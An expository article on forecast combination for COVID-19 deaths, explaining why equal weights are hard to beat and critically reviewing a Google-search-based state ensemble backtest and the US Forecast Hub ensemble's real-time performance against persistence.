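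The formula supports the idea that hub organizers should look for variety among models as well as accuracy. Combining 28 models with a relative MAE of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.5 would be as accurate as combining 28 models with a relative MAE of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.6. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that organizers group similar models before combining them. If four models are exact copies, a fifth is independent, and all have an error spread of 100, a plain mean gives the copies 80% of the weight and has a spread of 82. Averaging the copies first and then giving the fifth model half the weight reduces the spread to 71.

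But more diverse models can't remove all of the correlation. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, separate out the part of the error that no forecaster could have predicted. If a state unexpectedly adds 4,000 old deaths to its total, every model misses by about 4,000 more than it would have, and if the weights add up to one, the combined forecast keeps that error in full. Some of the 0.60 must come from surprises like this. Similar thinking also contributes, at least among economists. When Elliott and Liao estimated the unpredictable part of American GDP growth and removed it from the forecasters' errors, every pair they examined still had positively correlated errors.

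### Why equal weights are hard to beat

It seems obvious that better models should count for more. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts in 1969. If the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$, the weight on the first forecast that minimizes the variance is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

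and the second forecast gets the rest. Suppose the standard deviations are 100 and 120 deaths and the correlation is 0.6. The best weights are 0.72 and 0.28, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 96.0. With equal weights it's 98.5. So even a forecaster who somehow knew the true standard deviations and correlation would gain less than 3%.

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, which makes the weights random. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) showed in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this randomness can bias the combination even if both forecasts are unbiased, since the errors in the weight may be related to the forecasts it multiplies. It also usually increases the combination's variance. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the increase is the variance of the weight times the variance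 of the difference between the two forecasts.

In the example, that difference has a standard deviation of 100, so its variance is 10,000. If the estimated weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.25, it adds 0.25² × 10,000, or 625, to the optimal variance of 9,216. The total of 9,841 is worse than the 9,700 from equal weights, which need no estimation. The estimated weight does better than equal weights only if its standard deviation is below about 0.22.

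Elliott and Liao calculate that, even in the conditions most favorable to estimation, estimating weights for $m$ models from $T$ past outcomes raises the mean squared error by about $(m-1)/T$ of its optimal value. For the two models here, estimated weights start to beat equal ones after about 19 weeks. For 28 models and 40 weeks of data, the increase is 27/40, or about 68%, so estimated weights would beat equal ones only if equal weights raised the error by more than that. Using all 50 states provides more data, but a national wave hits many states at once, so they aren't 50 independent tests.

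The problem is worse when the models are highly correlated, as many in the American hub were. If the correlation in the example is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the best weights are 1.29 and −0.29, and forecasts of 900 and 1,000 combine to 871, which is lower than either. If a few unusual weeks led someone to estimate the two standard deviations the wrong way round, the weights would swap and the combined forecast would be 1,029.

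A safer approach is to ignore the correlation and weight by past accuracy alone, as in the five-model example. For the two models with a correlation of 0.6, this gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41 and a standard deviation of 96.9, which is more than half of the possible improvement. Mistakenly swapping the two standard deviations would only change the first weight from 0.59 to 0.41. Timmermann notes in *Forecast Combinations* (2006) that simple combinations that ignore correlations often beat those that use estimates of the optimal weights.

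Claeskens and colleagues compared equal weights, estimated optimal weights, and estimated weights that ignore the correlation between forecast errors. They simulated each setting a million times, with 30 past observations. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimated optimal weights had an error variance roughly 3–4% higher than equal weights, while weights that ignored the correlation raised it by about 1% at most. When one forecast was much better than the other, both kinds of estimated weights could reduce error variance by up to about 15% compared with equal weights. Equal weights are therefore a good default for models of similar quality, but not when some are clearly bad.

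In that situation, dropping the bad forecasts may be enough. Elliott and Liao show that, for models with equally large and positively correlated errors, optimal weights gain most when the best combination discards some forecasts and averages the rest. They also compared the methods on real forecasts of American GDP, using 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. On data not used to fit the weights, the plain average was more accurate in about half the groups, so fitting weights brought little benefit for the extra effort.

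Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Zischke and others, who argue that in large samples the uncertainty comes entirely from fitting the component models, and estimating the weights adds none. This may be right for long economic series, but it's less relevant to the first year of a pandemic, when there are few weeks of data to learn from. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, consider equal weights a reasonable choice for a new epidemic because no model has a track record. Four-week forecasts have a further problem, since nobody can score them until a month later. By then a new wave may have begun, and the model that did best in the last one may not do best again. Experiments that recombine the hub's own forecasts can test whether trained weights helped in practice.

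Choosing the model that performed best recently is even riskier. If five models are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the one that happens to rank first still has an error spread of $\sigma$, while the mean of the five forecasts has a spread of 0.82$\sigma$. Selection helps only if the differences between models are large and last long enough to exploit.

### When an ensemble loses to persistence

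Averaging models does not guarantee that the ensemble beats persistence. Under the formula's assumptions, the ensemble's relative MAE is a typical component's relative MAE multiplied by the factor in the table. With 28 models and a correlation of 0.6, the ensemble mean would still beat persistence if each component's MAE were up to 27% higher than that of persistence. With a correlation of 0.95, each component's MAE could be only about 2% higher.

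In an extreme case, all the models react slowly. Suppose three models predict next week's deaths by averaging weekly deaths over the last two, three and four weeks respectively, which is a sensible way to smooth out reporting noise. The table shows their forecasts when deaths are rising and when they are falling.

| | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|
| Last four weeks | 700, 800, 900, 1,000 | 1,000, 900, 800, 700 |
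| Two-week average | 950 | 750 |
| Three-week average | 900 | 800 |
| Four-week average | 850 | 850 |
| **Mean of the three** | 900 | 800 |
| **Persistence** | 1,000 | 700 |
| **Actual deaths next week** | 1,100 | 600 |

The ensemble is off by 200 in both weeks and persistence is off by 100, so the ensemble's relative MAE is 2. Over the two weeks, each model is unbiased, because it's too low when deaths rise and too high by the same amount when they fall. But the models are all too low or all too high together, so their errors have a correlation of 1 and don't cancel. Changing the combining rule wouldn't help, because any average, median or selection of these forecasts lies between the lowest and the highest, and persistence is closer to the truth than any of the three.

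If the trend continues, the relative gap narrows at longer horizons. After four weeks of the same rise, persistence misses by 400 and the ensemble by 500, a relative MAE of 1.25. If deaths instead vary randomly around a constant level, the same ensemble is more accurate, because persistence repeats whatever noise was in the last count. The spread of the ensemble's errors is then about 19% smaller.

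## A developers' backtest: the search-data ensemble for US states

An ensemble can beat persistence even when none of its components does. Ma and Yang built three models of weekly deaths for the 50 states and Washington, DC (51 "states" from here on), and an ensemble that each week used whichever model had the lowest recent error. In a backtest covering July 2020 to October 2021, all three models had a higher average one-week RMSE than persistence, but the ensemble had a lower one. Some details of the backtest make the four-week figures hard to trust.

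### The three component models

The first component, ARGO, is a linear regression. For each of the next 28 days, it predicts a state's deaths from the last seven daily death counts, up to four earlier case counts, Google searches for 23 terms and the day of the week. It then adds the days up into weeks. That makes about 40 coefficients to estimate from 56 days of data, so Ma and Yang use a penalized regression called the lasso. It chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimize

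$$\sum_{t}\left(y_{t+l}-\hat{y}_{t+l}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

where $l$ is the number of days ahead. The second term makes large coefficients costly and sets many weak ones to exactly zero.

The developers started with 256 queries related to COVID-19. For each query, they tried lags of 4 to 35 days and kept the lag that best fitted daily deaths from April to June 2020. They then selected 23 terms with a correlation above 0.5. "Loss of taste" had the highest correlation, 0.91 at a lag of 24 days, which makes sense for an early symptom. "Covid 19 vaccine" had a correlation of 0.82 at a lag of seven days, before any vaccine was available. US deaths were falling for most of those three months, so any search that was losing popularity would have correlated with them. However, the selection period ended before the test began.

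The searches also help less at longer horizons. A forecast made 28 days ahead can't use searches from 24 days before the target date, because they haven't happened yet. Only 7 of the 23 terms have a best lag of 28 days or more, so for the others the model has to use searches older than the best lag.

The second component, ARGOX-2Step, pools information across states. It adapts a method that Yang, Ning and Kou (2021) developed for flu in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*. It predicts the change in weekly deaths for 45 states together, using four inputs per state: the previous change, and the gaps between the latest count and three estimates (from state searches, regional searches and the national regression). Each state's forecast can therefore draw on 180 inputs, but there are only 30 weeks of data to fit the model, so it shrinks the estimated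 relationships to compensate. The other six states get separate models because they are remote or their deaths followed those in the rest of the country poorly.

The third component, ARGOX-NatConstraint, makes the forecasts for 49 states add up to the national forecast. Its formula implies a correction of the same number of deaths in every state. If the state forecasts fall 4,900 deaths short of the national one, the model adds 100 deaths to each state's forecast, in California and Wyoming alike. This probably explains why its four-week RMSE was about 80 in Wyoming, Maine and Utah. Persistence had an RMSE of only 15 in Wyoming, but in California the third component was far more accurate than persistence, with an RMSE of 510 compared with 801.

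For each state and horizon, the winner-takes-all rule selects whichever of the three models has the lowest mean squared error over 15 weeks. It selected ARGO about 40% of the time, ARGOX-2Step about a third and ARGOX-NatConstraint about a quarter.

### The gain over persistence

Ma and Yang calculated each measure for each state and then averaged over the 51 states.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
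|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RMSE**, ensemble | 75.9 | 88.4 | 104.0 | 119.3 |
| **RMSE**, persistence | 83.1 | 108.0 | 131.1 | 155.3 |
| Reduction | 9% | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| **MAE**, ensemble | 42.3 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 80.1 |
| **MAE**, persistence | 46.1 | 62.7 | 81.4 | 101.9 |
| Reduction | 8% | 19% | 23% | 21% |
| **Correlation**, ensemble | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| **Correlation**, persistence | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

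The reductions in RMSE and MAE are similar, so a few reporting accidents can't explain the whole advantage. Ohio, which reported a backlog of deaths in February 2021, accounts for about a fifth of the total RMSE gain at one week. But it also accounts for a large share of persistence's error, so leaving it out lowers the gain only from 8.7% to 8.2%.

Large states influence these averages most. In the median state, the ensemble's RMSE was 9% lower than persistence's at one week, similar to the average, but only 16% lower at four weeks. California alone accounts for almost 18% of the total four-week gain.

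The paper also reports a smaller four-week gain in a second table, which compares the search-data ensemble with models from the American hub, whose own ensemble did best. Persistence has a four-week RMSE of 145.0 there and the search-data ensemble 123.9, a reduction of 15%, compared with 23% in the first table. The two tables presumably cover slightly different weeks. The one-week gain is about the same in both.

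It's less clear how much the Google searches contributed. Ma and Yang compared ARGO's forecasts of national deaths with and without search data, and adding the data lowered RMSE by 12% at one week, 25% at two, 23% at three and 16% at four. In the journal version of the paper, which extended the test to March 2022, the reductions were 1%, 9%, 10% and 22%. Ma and Yang made this comparison only at the national level, so the state ensemble might have done about as well without search data.

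### How selection can beat all of its components

Suppose persistence misses by 60 deaths in each of eight weeks. Model A misses by 20 in each of the first four weeks and by 100 in each of the last four, and model B does the reverse. Both models have an RMSE of 72, worse than persistence's 60. Suppose a forecaster starts with A and then always uses the model with the smaller miss in the latest week whose outcome is known. For one-week forecasts, the forecaster misses by 100 only in week five, then switches to B. The resulting RMSE is 40, well below persistence's.

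Selection helps here because each model stays accurate for longer than the forecaster takes to notice a change. But in a four-week forecast, the latest known outcome is four weeks older than the target, so the forecaster would keep using A through all four of its bad weeks and have an RMSE of 72.

The ensemble can also gain by using different models in different states. A forecaster who always used ARGOX-NatConstraint in California and never in Wyoming would beat anyone who used one model everywhere. The state tables make it possible to separate this effect from the gain from switching models over time. The row "best fixed choice" below takes the component with the lowest RMSE in each state over the whole test and averages those 51 figures. Nobody could have made this choice in advance, but it shows how low the error could be without ever switching models within a state.

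| RMSE | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 86.6 | 108.5 | 129.5 | 168.5 |
| ARGOX-2Step | 86.3 | 122.8 | 157.6 | 239.9 |
| ARGOX-NatConstraint | 86.4 | 111.3 | 142.8 | 200.8 |
| Best fixed choice in each state | 78.9 | 99.7 | 123.0 | 153.0 |
| Persistence | 83.1 | 108.0 | 131.1 | 155.3 |
| Ensemble | 75.9 | 88.4 | 104.0 | 119.3 |

At one week, the best fixed choice already beats persistence, and the ensemble is another 4% better. At four weeks, the best fixed choice is barely better than persistence, but the ensemble is 22% better than the best fixed choice. So almost all of the four-week gain over persistence must come from switching models at the right times. In Illinois, for example, the components had four-week RMSEs of 250, 560 and 727 and persistence had 246, while the ensemble had 177.

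### Whether future errors entered the selection

This is a surprisingly good result for a rule that has to use old information. For example, a four-week forecast made on Saturday 2 January 2021 was for the week ending 30 January. The most recent four-week forecast that anyone could have scored when it was made was the one from 5 December, for the week ending 2 January. The outcomes of the forecasts made on 12, 19 and 26 December had not happened yet.

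In a backtest, though, all the errors are already in a table. A program that takes the last 15 forecasts by the date they were made would include three errors that nobody could have known on 2 January, and those three would be the most useful for choosing the next model. This problem wouldn't arise for one-week forecasts, because the outcome of last week's forecast is known by then.

Ma and Yang write only that they evaluate each model over "a training period of 15 weeks", which doesn't settle whether the selection rule used information from after the forecast date. The results look somewhat like what such a leak would produce. The ensemble's lead over the best fixed choice grows from 4% at one week to 11%, 15% and 22% at two, three and four weeks, even though a rule without a leak would have to rely on older information at longer horizons. But the lead could also grow without a leak, because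 the components differ much more at four weeks than at one, so there is more to gain from choosing well. And because the rule squares the errors, one very large error can rule out a model immediately. The published numbers fit either explanation, so the one-week gain of 9% is more reliable than the gains at longer horizons, though it is also the smallest.

The length of the window is also unclear. The preprint gives 15 weeks in its description of the method but 30 weeks in its account of the state test. That test began on 4 July 2020, so a 30-week window would reach back to December 2019, before the data start. The journal version gives 15 weeks throughout, so the 30 may be a mistake.

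But even a 15-week window is too long for the start of the test. The death data begin on 21 January 2020. With 56 days of training data, ARGO could not have made a full four-week forecast before about 19 April, and the outcomes of 15 weekly forecasts would not have been known until late August. For the first seven weeks or so, the ensemble must have used a shorter window or some other rule for its four-week forecasts, and Ma and Yang don't say which.

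### Two sets of death counts

The persistence forecast in this test repeats the latest weekly death count from the New York Times, but Ma and Yang score it against counts from Johns Hopkins. If the Times reports 100 deaths and Johns Hopkins reports 110 in each of two weeks, persistence misses by 10 even though neither count changed.

There was a good reason to use New York Times counts for persistence. Johns Hopkins later corrected old counts and the newspaper did not, so the newspaper's data are closer to what a forecaster would have seen. The component models also use New York Times data, so the mismatch with Johns Hopkins hurts them too, but a regression may correct for some of it and persistence can't. This matters most at one week, where the ensemble's RMSE was only 7 deaths lower than persistence's. A cleaner baseline would have repeated the Johns Hopkins count as published on each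 forecast date, which the American hub had archived.

The paper also doesn't specify which series was used to calculate the errors for the selection rule. If it was the corrected Johns Hopkins series, corrections made after the forecast date could have influenced the choice of model.

### Where persistence won

The supplement has a table for every state, so it's possible to count where the ensemble lost.

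| Horizon | States with higher RMSE than persistence | States with higher MAE than persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12 | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 3 | 3 |
| 3 weeks | 3 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 10 | 3 |

At one week, the ensemble had a higher RMSE than the naive baseline in 12 states: Alabama, Delaware, Illinois, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Vermont, Virginia, Washington, Wisconsin and Wyoming. In half of these the difference was less than 2%, which is closer to a draw. The difference was largest in Virginia, at 27% (208 against 163). The ensemble did worse on both RMSE and MAE in only six states: Alabama, Delaware, South Dakota, Vermont, Virginia and Wyoming.

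Persistence had a lower RMSE than the ensemble in Colorado, South Dakota and Vermont at two weeks; in Louisiana, Vermont and Wyoming at three weeks; and in Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Utah and Wisconsin at four weeks. In eight of those last ten states, the ensemble still had the lower MAE. Its errors were smaller on average but included a few very large ones, which is a risk of relying on a single model each week. In Colorado, the ensemble's RMSE was 60% higher than persistence's (175 against 109).

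The ensemble beat persistence in about three quarters of the states at one week and in more than nine in ten at two and three weeks. This is more convincing than the averages alone, even though the states aren't independent tests.

In Ma and Yang's tables, at least one component had a lower RMSE than the ensemble in ten states at one week and in five at four weeks, although they also write that the ensemble outperformed its components in every state at every horizon. In Ohio, the ensemble's one-week RMSE was 539, while its three components had RMSEs of 454, 502 and 514. The rule must have switched between components at the wrong times there, perhaps because of the backlog.

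### Prediction intervals

The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 88.2% of outcomes at one week, with coverage ranging from 79% in Wyoming to 94% in Georgia. Coverage fell to 86% at two weeks, 83% at three and 78% at four. At four weeks, 22% of outcomes therefore fell outside the intervals, compared with the 5% expected if the intervals were well calibrated.

The intervals are too narrow partly because Ma and Yang use the interval of whichever component the rule selected, which doesn't allow for the chance that the rule chose the wrong component. The journal version repeats the figure of 88.2% even though its test period is five months longer, so the figure may not have been updated.

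### Design choices made with hindsight

Ma and Yang argue that they had limited room to overfit because they took ARGO and ARGOX-2Step from earlier work on flu with few changes. This is a fair point, since a method designed for another disease can't have been tuned to the COVID-19 winter of 2020–21.

Two other design decisions seem to rest on results from the test period itself, although each may have had only a small effect. The developers added ARGOX-NatConstraint after finding that the state forecasts from ARGOX-2Step added up to a worse national forecast than ARGO's. They also smoothed ARGO's coefficients over three days because this slightly improved accuracy.

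A backtest like this one can show that, with data from the time, some choice of models and rules would have predicted state deaths better than persistence. But a forecaster in July 2020 might not have made that choice. The best evidence on this question comes from running the same method, unchanged, on later data.

### Later tests by the same group

In the journal version, Ma and Yang ran a later version of the method and extended the state test to 5 March 2022, which added most of the Delta wave's decline and the first Omicron wave. The gains held up well, but every component again had a higher one-week RMSE than persistence.

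Ma, Ning and Yang (2022) added a fourth component in *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information*. It forecasts each state separately and uses rates of flu-like illness in neighboring states, which might include COVID-19 patients before they appear in the death count. The expanded ensemble did better than the original at one to three weeks and about the same at four. But this test covered the same states and months as the first, so it isn't independent evidence that the method works.

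The peer-reviewed version in *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2023) is more informative because it runs to 13 August 2022. It also includes a new run of the original ensemble. The table shows how much lower each ensemble's RMSE was than persistence's, with a minus sign where it was higher.

| Ensemble | Test ends | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
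|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | October 2021 | 9% | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| Original | March 2022 | 11% | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| Original, new run | August 2022 | −3% | 4% | −2% | −4% |
| With flu data | October 2021 | 16% | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| With flu data | August 2022 | 12% | 6% | 1% | 1% |

In the longest test, the original ensemble no longer beat persistence on RMSE, and the ensemble with flu data clearly did so only at one and two weeks. Both had lower MAE than persistence at all four horizons, by 4%, 4%, 11% and 4% for the original ensemble and by 8%, 9%, 15% and 15% for the flu version. As in the ten states above, the ensembles were usually closer than persistence but sometimes missed by a lot. The flu version's 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes at one week and 89% at two, a little better than before.

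The tests in the two papers don't seem to be fully comparable, so their results may not mean that the method stopped working in 2022. In the journal version, persistence had a four-week RMSE of 169.6 up to March 2022. Perfect forecasts in all of the next 23 weeks would only have lowered that to about 151, yet Ma and colleagues report 148.4. The death data or the scoring must have changed between the two papers. The models may have changed too, since the 2023 study added hospital admissions as an input for predicting deaths.

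The 2023 study reports that in Georgia the ensemble used the new flu component while deaths were rising from July to October 2021, then went back to the older model around the peak in early October. It did much the same in the Omicron wave. Ma and colleagues present this as a strength of the method. The timing is remarkably good for a rule based on average errors over 15 weeks, and their description of the rule doesn't specify whether all of those errors were known when the forecast was made.

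## Real-time forecasts in the United States

The American hub's ensemble did better in real time than the search-data ensemble did in a backtest, although hindsight should, if anything, have favored the backtest. In Ma and Yang's comparison, the hub ensemble's MAE for the states, averaged over the four horizons, was 20% lower than their method's.

Cramer and colleagues scored 79 weeks of the hub's forecasts, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 places: the 50 states, Washington, DC, Puerto Rico, Guam, the US Virgin Islands and the whole country. The period includes the end of the first wave, the summer 2020 wave, the much larger winter wave and most of the Delta wave.

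### Which forecasts counted

Each team named one main model in advance. Cramer and colleagues included that model if the team had submitted complete quantiles for all four horizons, for at least 25 of 51 places (the states and the nation), in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Twenty-eight models met these criteria, including the hub's own ensemble and baseline.

The ensemble drew on many more models, since it accepted any complete set of death forecasts. In the first ten months of 2021, an average of 41 models a week forecast deaths. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* counted 82 models in the archive that had forecast weekly deaths four weeks ahead by February 2022. Teams that gave up early are missing from the 28, and they may have been less accurate. Their absence doesn't change the ensemble's score, but it probably makes the typical model look a little better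 than it was.

The hub first submitted an ensemble for incident deaths in the week ending 6 June 2020, so the ensemble has no score for the first six weeks. The hub switched from a mean to a median seven weeks later, so the ensemble was a median in 66 of the 73 scored weeks.

A median was a sensible precaution because the project accepted forecasts from anyone. According to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, before the switch to a median its organizers checked by eye whether forecasts of cumulative deaths fitted the reported data, a step they later dropped. Two of the 28 models were bad enough to matter, with more than twice the baseline's MAE.

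### How the baseline got its ranges

The hub created its baseline in May 2020 and built the ranges around the latest count from each place's own history.

Suppose a state reported 100, 130, 120, 160 and 180 deaths in successive weeks. The weekly changes are +30, −10, +40 and +20. The hub added the same changes with their signs reversed, which gives eight possible changes between −40 and +40, and smoothed out the gaps between them. For a one-week forecast, it drew 100,000 changes at random and added each to the latest count, 180. For a four-week forecast, it added four random changes to that count each time. It then took the quantiles of the results, set the median to exactly 180 and cut off anything below zero.

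Because of the reversed signs, the baseline does not include trends. It gives a fall in deaths the same probability as a rise, even though deaths rose in three of the four weeks in the example. The forecast ranges still widen with the horizon. Without the smoothing, the standard deviation is 27 deaths at one week and 55 at four weeks.

The baseline's independent draws make its ranges too narrow during a long wave, when one rise tends to follow another. If deaths had risen by 30 every week and kept doing so, the baseline's standard deviation at four weeks would be 60, but the count would rise by 120. The narrow ranges could give an ensemble some advantage on WIS, but they can't affect MAE, which uses only the central prediction.

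### Adjusting for missing forecasts

Only a few models filed every week for every state, and a team that skipped the winter of 2020–21 would have had a low average error just because it avoided the hardest weeks. Cramer and colleagues therefore compared models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both had made. For model $m$, they took the geometric mean of its ratios to all $M$ models other than the baseline, and then divided by the same quantity for the baseline, $B$:

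$$\theta_m = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\overline{\text{WIS}}_m}{\overline{\text{WIS}}_k}\right)^{1/M} \qquad \text{relative WIS}_m = \frac{\theta_m}{\theta_B}$$

Each bar means an average over the forecasts that the two models share. The product includes the model's ratio to itself, which is 1.

For example, suppose the baseline's average score is 10 in quiet weeks and 100 in an equal number of wave weeks. Model X scores 8 and 80. Model Y scores 9 in quiet weeks and submits no forecasts during the wave. Dividing each model's plain average by the baseline's gives X a relative score of 44/55, or 0.80, and Y a score of 9/55, or 0.16, so Y looks far better than X only because it skipped the wave. With the pairwise method, $\theta$ is 0.943 for X, 1.061 for Y and 1.179 for the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's $\theta$ gives X a relative score of 0.80 and Y a score of 0.90.

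The method assumes that doing well against the other models is about equally hard in every week and place. If Y would have failed badly during the wave, its score of 0.90 overstates its accuracy. The ensemble missed only six weeks, so its score depends much less on this assumption.

### The overall result

The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, the lowest of the 28 models. The table compares it with some of the other models across the 50 states and four horizons.

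| Model | Relative WIS | Relative MAE | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| CEID-Walk | 1.00 | 1.03 | 78% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| DDS-NBDS | 1.25 | 2.19 | 86% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

The ensemble beat the baseline by nearly as much on MAE as on WIS, so the way the hub built the baseline's ranges can't explain most of its advantage. Ranges did matter for some other models. Covid19Sim-Simulator had a 15% lower MAE than the baseline but a slightly higher WIS, because its 95% intervals contained only about a third of outcomes.

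Of the 26 models other than the ensemble and the baseline, 17 beat the baseline, with a relative WIS below 1, and nine did not. One of the nine, epiforecasts-ensemble1, was also an ensemble, as its name indicates, and its errors were about three times the baseline's. A few extreme forecasts may account for much of this, because in Ma and Yang's comparison, which starts in July 2020, its average MAE was only 3% higher than that of persistence, while its RMSE was 38% higher.

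Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models for each combination of place, week and horizon, and the hub's ensemble was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. Some models alternated between the top and bottom quarters. These models tended to be overconfident, which improves a model's score when its central prediction is right but worsens it a lot when the prediction is wrong.

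### The advantage at each horizon

At one week, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline. They scored between 24.9 and 34.3, while the baseline scored 35.8, so the best model was only 30% better. At four weeks, 19 models beat the baseline, and the best scored 39.9 against the baseline's 70.1, which is 43% better.

Ma and Yang's comparison gives the hub ensemble's point errors at every horizon for July 2020 to October 2021. The state rows are averages over the 50 states and Washington, DC.

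| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **States: MAE**, ensemble | 36.0 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| **States: MAE**, persistence | 45.8 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 93.4 |
| Relative MAE | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| **States: RMSE**, ensemble | 62.2 | 71.4 | 80.6 | 92.8 |
| **States: RMSE**, persistence | 82.9 | 106.0 | 125.9 | 145.0 |
| **States: correlation**, ensemble | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
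| **States: correlation**, persistence | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| **Nation: MAE**, ensemble | 966 | 1,168 | 1,437 | 1,780 |
| **Nation: MAE**, persistence | 1,370 | 2,111 | 2,875 | 3,576 |
| Relative MAE | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Nation: RMSE**, ensemble | 1,389 | 1,706 | 2,015 | 2,432 |
| **Nation: RMSE**, persistence | 1,978 | 2,954 | 3,814 | 4,672 |
| **Nation: correlation**, ensemble | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
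| **Nation: correlation**, persistence | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Ma and Yang found that the ensemble's MAE for the states, averaged over the four horizons, was 46.2, compared with 69.6 for persistence. The ratio, 0.66, matches Cramer and colleagues' figure. The two results aren't independent, since they come from the same forecasts and mostly the same months. But Ma and Yang made no pairwise adjustment and used their own persistence forecast, based on New York Times counts, so neither the adjustment nor the details of the hub's baseline seem to explain the ratio. They were also comparing the hub's ensemble with their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favor the ensemble.

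The table also shows that, for the same accuracy, the ensemble could forecast at least a week further ahead than persistence, and about two weeks further at the longer horizons. Its two-week forecasts for the states had an MAE of 42.1 deaths, compared with 45.8 for persistence at one week. Its four-week forecasts had a lower MAE than persistence at two weeks.

The ensemble's advantage over persistence was larger nationally than in the states, and its national MAE was about half that of persistence at three and four weeks. This would be expected if much of the error in the states is reporting noise. Late reports in one state partly offset early ones in another, so more of the week-to-week change in the national count reflects the epidemic itself, which models have some chance of predicting.

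For national deaths, however, UMass-MechBayes had a lower MAE than the ensemble at all four horizons, by 5% on average. For state deaths, the two were practically tied at one week, and the ensemble was 8% better at four weeks. The national figures come from a single series of little more than a year, so small differences between them need a significance test.

### How much of the advantage came from backlogs

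A backlog of old deaths can greatly inflate a model's advantage over persistence. Suppose a state reports 100 deaths every week for 50 weeks, except for one week when it clears a backlog and reports 1,000. A model that always predicts 100 is wrong only in the backlog week, by 900. Persistence is wrong by 900 that week and again when it repeats the 1,000, which happens one week later for one-week forecasts and four weeks later for four-week forecasts. At every horizon, the model's MAE is 18 and persistence's is 36, so the relative MAE is 0.5, although the model forecasts the epidemic itself no better than persistence does.

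If Johns Hopkins later moves the extra deaths to the weeks in which they occurred, the model's advantage grows. Most of its single large miss disappears, but persistence still misses by about 900 deaths because the hub made its baseline forecast from the count as first published.

*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* found changes in reporting patterns in 15 places, including deaths moved to earlier dates in Delaware, Ohio, Rhode Island and Indiana, sharp jumps in Oklahoma and Nebraska, and a sudden drop in West Virginia. Three ways of combining models all scored noticeably badly in Ohio, Oklahoma, Nebraska and West Virginia. An ensemble can't predict the next reporting backlog, although it can filter out one that has already appeared.

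Backlogs seem to explain only part of the ensemble's advantage. CEID-Walk, essentially a persistence forecast with a simple outlier rule, had the same WIS as the baseline and a slightly higher MAE. If ignoring odd counts were enough to produce the ensemble's advantage, CEID-Walk should have beaten the baseline comfortably, although a better outlier rule might have done more. Cramer and colleagues also found that relative WIS and the rankings changed little when they left out individual outlying or revised observations.

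The ensemble's relative MAE fell from 0.79 at one week to 0.61 at four, which is also evidence against backlogs as the main explanation. In the example above, the relative MAE is 0.5 at both horizons. With a real epidemic added, the models' own errors would grow with the horizon, so ignoring a backlog would bring a proportionally smaller benefit and the relative MAE would rise. It most likely fell because the models had some information about where deaths were heading.

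### Where the ensemble won

The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in all 55 places. The margin varied a lot. Its relative WIS was 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, 0.5 in California, Massachusetts and the nation, and 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

Bad data probably contributed a good deal to some of the largest margins. Indiana audited old records in February 2021, and New Jersey reported a large batch of deaths in early summer 2020 that distorted the baseline's next forecast. The trend itself may have mattered more in California, which had an enormous winter wave.

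The ensemble had little room to improve on persistence in Vermont. A state that reports two or three deaths in most weeks has no clear trend to predict, and persistence is often off by only one or two. In such states, the way a study handles weeks with zero deaths can change the result. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* removed all weeks with zero or negative deaths as implausible, while Cramer and colleagues removed only the negative ones. Zero can be the true count in a small state, and removing those weeks discards some of persistence's best forecasts.

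The figure for each place also combines all four horizons, so the ensemble may not have beaten the baseline at every horizon in every place. Errors at three and four weeks are larger and count for more in the average. The ensemble could have done worse than the baseline at one week in several states and still have beaten it on average in all of them. The search-data ensemble did worse than persistence at one week in 12 states.

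### When the ensemble won

The ensemble's average WIS across the states was lower than the baseline's in every week of the evaluation for forecasts four weeks ahead. For forecasts one week ahead, it was higher in three weeks out of 73.

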